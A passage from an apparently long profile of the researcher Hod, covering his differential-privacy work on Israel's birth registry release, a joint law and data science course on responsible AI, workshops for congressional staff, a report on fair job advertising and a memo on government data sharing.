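Results were less clear for choosing the settings of programs that generate synthetic data, including PrivBayes. Data from language models gave the best overall balance, but no method was best on every measure. Data with random relationships between the fields was sometimes good enough. On the workplace survey, settings chosen with such data lowered PrivBayes's accuracy on table counts by only 0.056 compared with the best settings, while the closest language-model method listed lowered it by 0.070. For classification, the best language-model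 method did better, with a loss of 0.016 compared with 0.043 for the random data. Realistic relationships therefore seem to matter for some purposes but not others.

In the vast majority of cases, ordinary public data gave the best or second-best estimate of how accuracy changes with the privacy budget. Hod and colleagues expected this to be because the public data resembled the private data more closely, but two standard similarity measures did not explain which datasets were useful.

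The paper's strongest result thus concerns a task that was not part of the birth release. Hod and Canetti needed public data to choose settings and estimate accuracy, and the substitutes were less reliable for those tasks. An agency in the same position could use a language model to narrow down its settings, but would have less reason to rely on one to decide how large a privacy budget it needs. All three language models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

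### Plans for more data

Hod and Canetti call the release a pilot and expect the ministry to add more years and fields. The ministry does not seem to have announced any additions so far, though it may have added data to its portal without much publicity. In April 2025, Hod and colleagues still cited only the original release.

Either extension would make the privacy problem harder. Adding fields would spread the same number of births over more combinations, so noise would distort each count more. Adding years would mean that many mothers appear more than once. If the ministry released a second year with the same budget, the combined limit for a woman who gave birth in both years would be ε = 19.96.

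## Teaching responsible AI to students and lawmakers' staff

Hod's teaching prepares people for discussions like those behind the birth registry release, in which he and health officials had to agree on what "private" and "accurate" should mean in practice. Since spring 2020 he has helped teach a course in which law students and data science students work on AI cases together. In August 2023 he and five colleagues taught a two-day version to congressional staff in Washington. Students liked the first edition of the course, but the teachers have published little evidence of what students learned.

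### Where the course has run and who takes it

The course, "Responsible AI, Law, Ethics and Society", began at the University of Haifa and the Technion, a technical university in the same city. Its instructors were Niva Elkin-Koren, a law professor, and Avigdor Gal, a data scientist. The first syllabus, *Spring 2020* (2020), lists Hod as one of three teaching fellows. *Spring 2021* (2021), from the next edition, lists him as an instructor. By then Elkin-Koren had moved to Tel Aviv University, and Cornell Tech in New York had joined the course, with Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science.

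Boston University and Bocconi University in Milan replaced Cornell Tech in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 Hod and Talia Schwartz taught a separate edition for students at Boston University and UC Berkeley. The course's website, *Responsible AI, Law, Ethics & Society*, also lists editions at Tel Aviv and the Technion in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

About 20 master's students in law and about 20 senior undergraduates in data science took the first edition. Later editions admitted law undergraduates and computer science students at all levels, and Berkeley sent undergraduates in legal studies. Stanton also mentions business, but none of the university syllabuses from 2020 to 2024 lists business students in its description of the audience.

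### The argument for teaching the two professions together

Hod and his fellow teachers explained their approach in "Data science meets law", published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2022. The paper opens with an invented case in which a social media company wants to remove inciting posts without restricting free speech more than necessary. Its data scientists report that their algorithm removes 90% of inciting posts and that only 20% of the posts it removes are harmless. The company's lawyer then looks at a few dozen removed posts and finds some that nobody could consider inciting. The data scientists make the algorithm more cautious, after which only 5% of the posts it removes are harmless, but it catches only 70% of inciting posts.

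If there are 1,000 inciting posts, the first version removes 900 of them and 225 harmless posts. The second removes 700 inciting posts and about 37 harmless ones. The change means that about 188 fewer harmless posts are removed, but 200 more inciting ones are missed. Statistics can't determine whether that is a good trade-off, and the lawyer can't judge it until she understands that reducing one error increases the other.

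The data scientists in the case had also labeled their training examples using too simple a definition of incitement, a problem that no adjustment of this kind can fix. The lawyer could have corrected the definition if she had worked with them from the start.

Many universities teach ethics to computer science students in short units within other courses. Hod and his colleagues do not object to these units, but they chose a separate course for law and data science students because people from such different fields need time to build trust and a shared vocabulary. They limited the course to these two fields because lawyers and data scientists are among the main professionals likely to meet at work. Teachers from both fields run it, since data science students who hear about responsibility only from a lawyer may be tempted to "leave it to the lawyers".

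The invented case is a good argument for involving lawyers early in a project but a weaker one for a full course, because a few hours of training might have spared the lawyer and the data scientists much of the trouble. The teachers did not compare their course with shorter units, and by offering a two-day workshop they assume that people can learn at least some of the material quickly.

### A class on discrimination in hiring

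Each four-hour class centers on one task that neither profession can complete alone. In the first edition's opening class, on self-driving cars, teams argued over who was liable for a fault. To support their arguments, they had to test a model that recognizes traffic signs and find out whether its training had covered all weather conditions. In a later class, they acted as regulators and decided whether to demand a better explanation of a credit scoring system.

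The second class dealt with automated hiring, and teams represented opposing sides in a discrimination lawsuit. They first needed a definition of fairness. Data science students proposed measurable ones, such as equal false-positive rates, which here means that the program accepts the same share of unqualified men as of unqualified women. Law students suggested asking whether the decision would have changed if the applicant had been a different gender.

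These definitions can conflict. Suppose a program ranks applicants by years of uninterrupted employment and never sees their gender. It wrongly accepts 30 of 100 unqualified men and 10 of 100 unqualified women, so it fails the first test. If a team changes only the gender on a woman's application, the decision stays the same, so the program seems to pass the second. But her lawyer could reply that if she were a man, she might not have taken a career break to raise children, and the program might then have accepted her. The result depends on which other facts about her would change along with her gender, which cannot be determined from the program's data. Students in the course likewise concluded that measurable definitions were not enough.

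Teams stay together for the whole course and usually hand in a half-page memo and a few slides at the end of each class. Until 2022, their final project was to develop a new case study. *Spring 2023* (2023) replaced this with an audit of an AI system, in a sector and on values that the classes had not covered.

The teachers' website, *Teaching Responsible AI Together*, offers one activity to everyone and the rest to instructors who request them through a form. In the open activity, students balance human values against technical constraints. It closely matches the description of "AI & Us", a class on social welfare that opens the course in *Spring 2022* (2022). The teachers added an easier first class because the one on self-driving cars had confused students and put some off. Hod has also trained other teachers. He and Hofit Wasserman Rozen, a teaching fellow on the course, led an hour-long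 simulation at Tel Aviv University's one-day workshop, *Training for Responsible AI* (2022).

### Evidence that the teaching works

The only figures in the 2022 article come from a survey at the end of the course's first edition. Of 44 students, 35 replied, and 33 of those 35 would recommend the course to a fellow student to a great or very great extent. In their comments, they most often named the mixed teams as the most important part of the course and asked for less intense classes.

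The survey suggests that students valued the course, but it does not measure whether they became better at working with the other profession. The course had no before-and-after test and no comparison group. The teachers' anecdotes are mixed. One law student said she now "sees models everywhere", while another, among the best in her class, had never felt so frustrated. A data science student considered dropping out because he could not argue the way the lawyers did.

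The teachers acknowledge that they do not yet know what competence in responsible AI consists of, which makes it hard to test. Grades would not have helped much in measuring it in the early years, since the whole grade in 2021 depended on teamwork. In *Spring 2024* (2024), individual work and participation count for 40% of the grade, so a teacher could at least compare students within a team.

### The workshop for congressional staff

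Hod had taught the course from the start with Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, a legal scholar, and had wanted for some time to take the method outside universities. In their talk *Data Science Meets Law* at Mozilla's annual festival, Hod and Chagal-Feferkorn (2021) called technology and law "natural partners" and suggested using their approach in policymaking, civil society organizations and the technology industry.

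The office of Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico invited Hod to Washington in 2023. The workshop's sponsors were Boston University, the Technion, Tel Aviv University and IEEE-USA, which represents American engineers. Hod taught it with Elkin-Koren, Gal, Chagal-Feferkorn, Wasserman Rozen and Amit Ashkenazi, a former legal advisor to Israel's National Cyber Directorate.

Congressional staff interview experts before hearings, brief their senators and representatives, and help draft bills. The workshop aimed to teach them how choices in the design of an AI system affect its legal and ethical consequences, so that they could question experts more effectively. They needed a laptop but no technical background. According to the program, *Operationalizing Responsible AI* (2023), they met on August 7 and 8 for three sessions with a total of eight and a half hours of teaching:

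- **Trade-offs in design (2 hours).** Participants worked on a case about AI in social services, where each technical choice favors some values over others.
- **Foundation models (3.5 hours).** These are large general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Participants learned to write instructions for them, built small applications, and looked at the difficulties of testing such systems.
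- **Content moderation (3 hours).** Teams designed a system for moderating an online platform, weighing free speech against safety, privacy and other values, and received feedback.

Hod explained the second session in an interview with Stanton, saying that foundation models let developers create systems that "appear to work well" although nobody has properly evaluated their performance. Someone who trains a model from scratch usually has to collect labeled examples, and can set some aside to measure its errors. With a foundation model, a developer can write a few lines of instructions and have a convincing demonstration the same day, without any test data. Hod wanted staff to understand the limits of this technology and how to deploy it safely, "if at all in its current state".

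He also thought staff needed to examine claims about AI critically and "get a signal out of the noise", because companies, journalists and academics were publishing so much about it. He hoped to learn what problems staff faced, perhaps as the basis for another workshop, and to help them write more effective regulation.

Neither Stanton nor the program gives the number of participants or any feedback from them, so the workshop's effect on their work is unknown. The workshop may have influenced the course, though. The spring 2023 syllabus had no class on foundation models, but the next two editions Hod taught included one. These were *Spring 2024* and *Executive* (2023), a course for professionals in January and February 2024.

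The same team, without Wasserman Rozen, offered a shorter workshop in Geneva in November 2023 for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet. Its program, also titled *Operationalizing Responsible AI* (2023), kept the first two sessions and left out content moderation. The program describes Hod as a member of IEEE-USA's policy committee. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he has also held workshops with the US Department of Commerce and the German Federal Foreign Office.

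### The research clinic on job advertisements

At the clinic that Hod helped organize at HIIG in February 2021, twelve fellows from fields including law and computer science developed guidelines to make online job advertising fairer. Hod co-edited the report, but the fellows wrote the guidelines, which may not reflect his views.

*Increasing Fairness in Targeted Advertising* (Eren, Hondrich et al., 2021) describes two ways job ads can reach mostly men or mostly women even if the advertiser excludes nobody. Advertisers may have to pay more to reach women, so those with small budgets lose more of the automatic auctions for women's attention. The platform's predictions of who will click can also skew the audience. When researchers ran job ads on Facebook with identical audience settings, ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for lumber jobs reached one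 that was 72% male.

The fellows made recommendations for each stage of the process. When advertisers choose an audience, the platform should warn them if they select a legally protected characteristic, such as gender or age. It should also estimate the make-up of the audience before the ad runs. Large platforms should publish their job ads in a searchable library, with the settings advertisers chose and the audiences the ads reached.

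For ad delivery, the fellows proposed that users see non-personalized ads unless they opt in to personalized ones. For users who opted in, the platform would use only information they chose to share, such as qualifications, and would not draw conclusions from the behavior of similar users. The fellows also proposed an "Avatar" that would show users how the platform profiles them and let them change or remove characteristics. Because platforms might have little incentive to build it, they suggested starting with a separate app.

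These ideas address the second cause of skewed delivery better than the first. If a platform ranks jobs by a user's qualifications, stereotypes about similar users should matter less, but advertisers may still have to pay more to reach women. The library would show that imbalance but not correct it. The report illustrates the proposed tools with mock-ups but describes no trials with users or advertisers.

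### A proposal on sharing government data

Hod's work with the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, deals with privacy. In March 2025 it published *Increasing Responsible Data Sharing Capacity throughout Government*, a memo to the new US administration by Cummings, Hod and six colleagues (2025). To show why removing names is not enough to protect privacy, the memo cites the researcher Latanya Sweeney, who in 1997 identified the Massachusetts governor's medical record in a supposedly anonymous dataset.

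They recommended wider use of privacy-enhancing technologies, including differential privacy and secure multiparty computation, which lets several organizations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. A women's employment council in Boston has used secure multiparty computation to measure pay gaps across employers. The memo also cites Israel's birth registry as a precedent.

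Three of the six recommendations concern procedure. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write a step-by-step guide to deciding whether an agency needs such a technology, and which one. The White House budget office would require agencies to follow the guide each time they share data, then publish an inventory of their decisions and an annual report. Agencies could decide against using the technologies as long as they documented their reasoning.

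The other three concern staff. A "Responsible Data Sharing Corps" within the United States DOGE Service would send experts to agencies that need them. Its members would spend 20% of their time on training, and one-year fellowships would bring in specialists from universities and companies.

Cummings and colleagues put the guide first because NIST's existing publications explain the technologies but do not show agencies how to make the decision. Hod had faced this problem when he and Canetti set the birth registry's privacy budget, partly by looking at unrelated releases. A guide could make such choices more consistent, but agencies would still need experts to apply it. The memo includes no estimate of how many experts the corps would need or how much the corps would cost.
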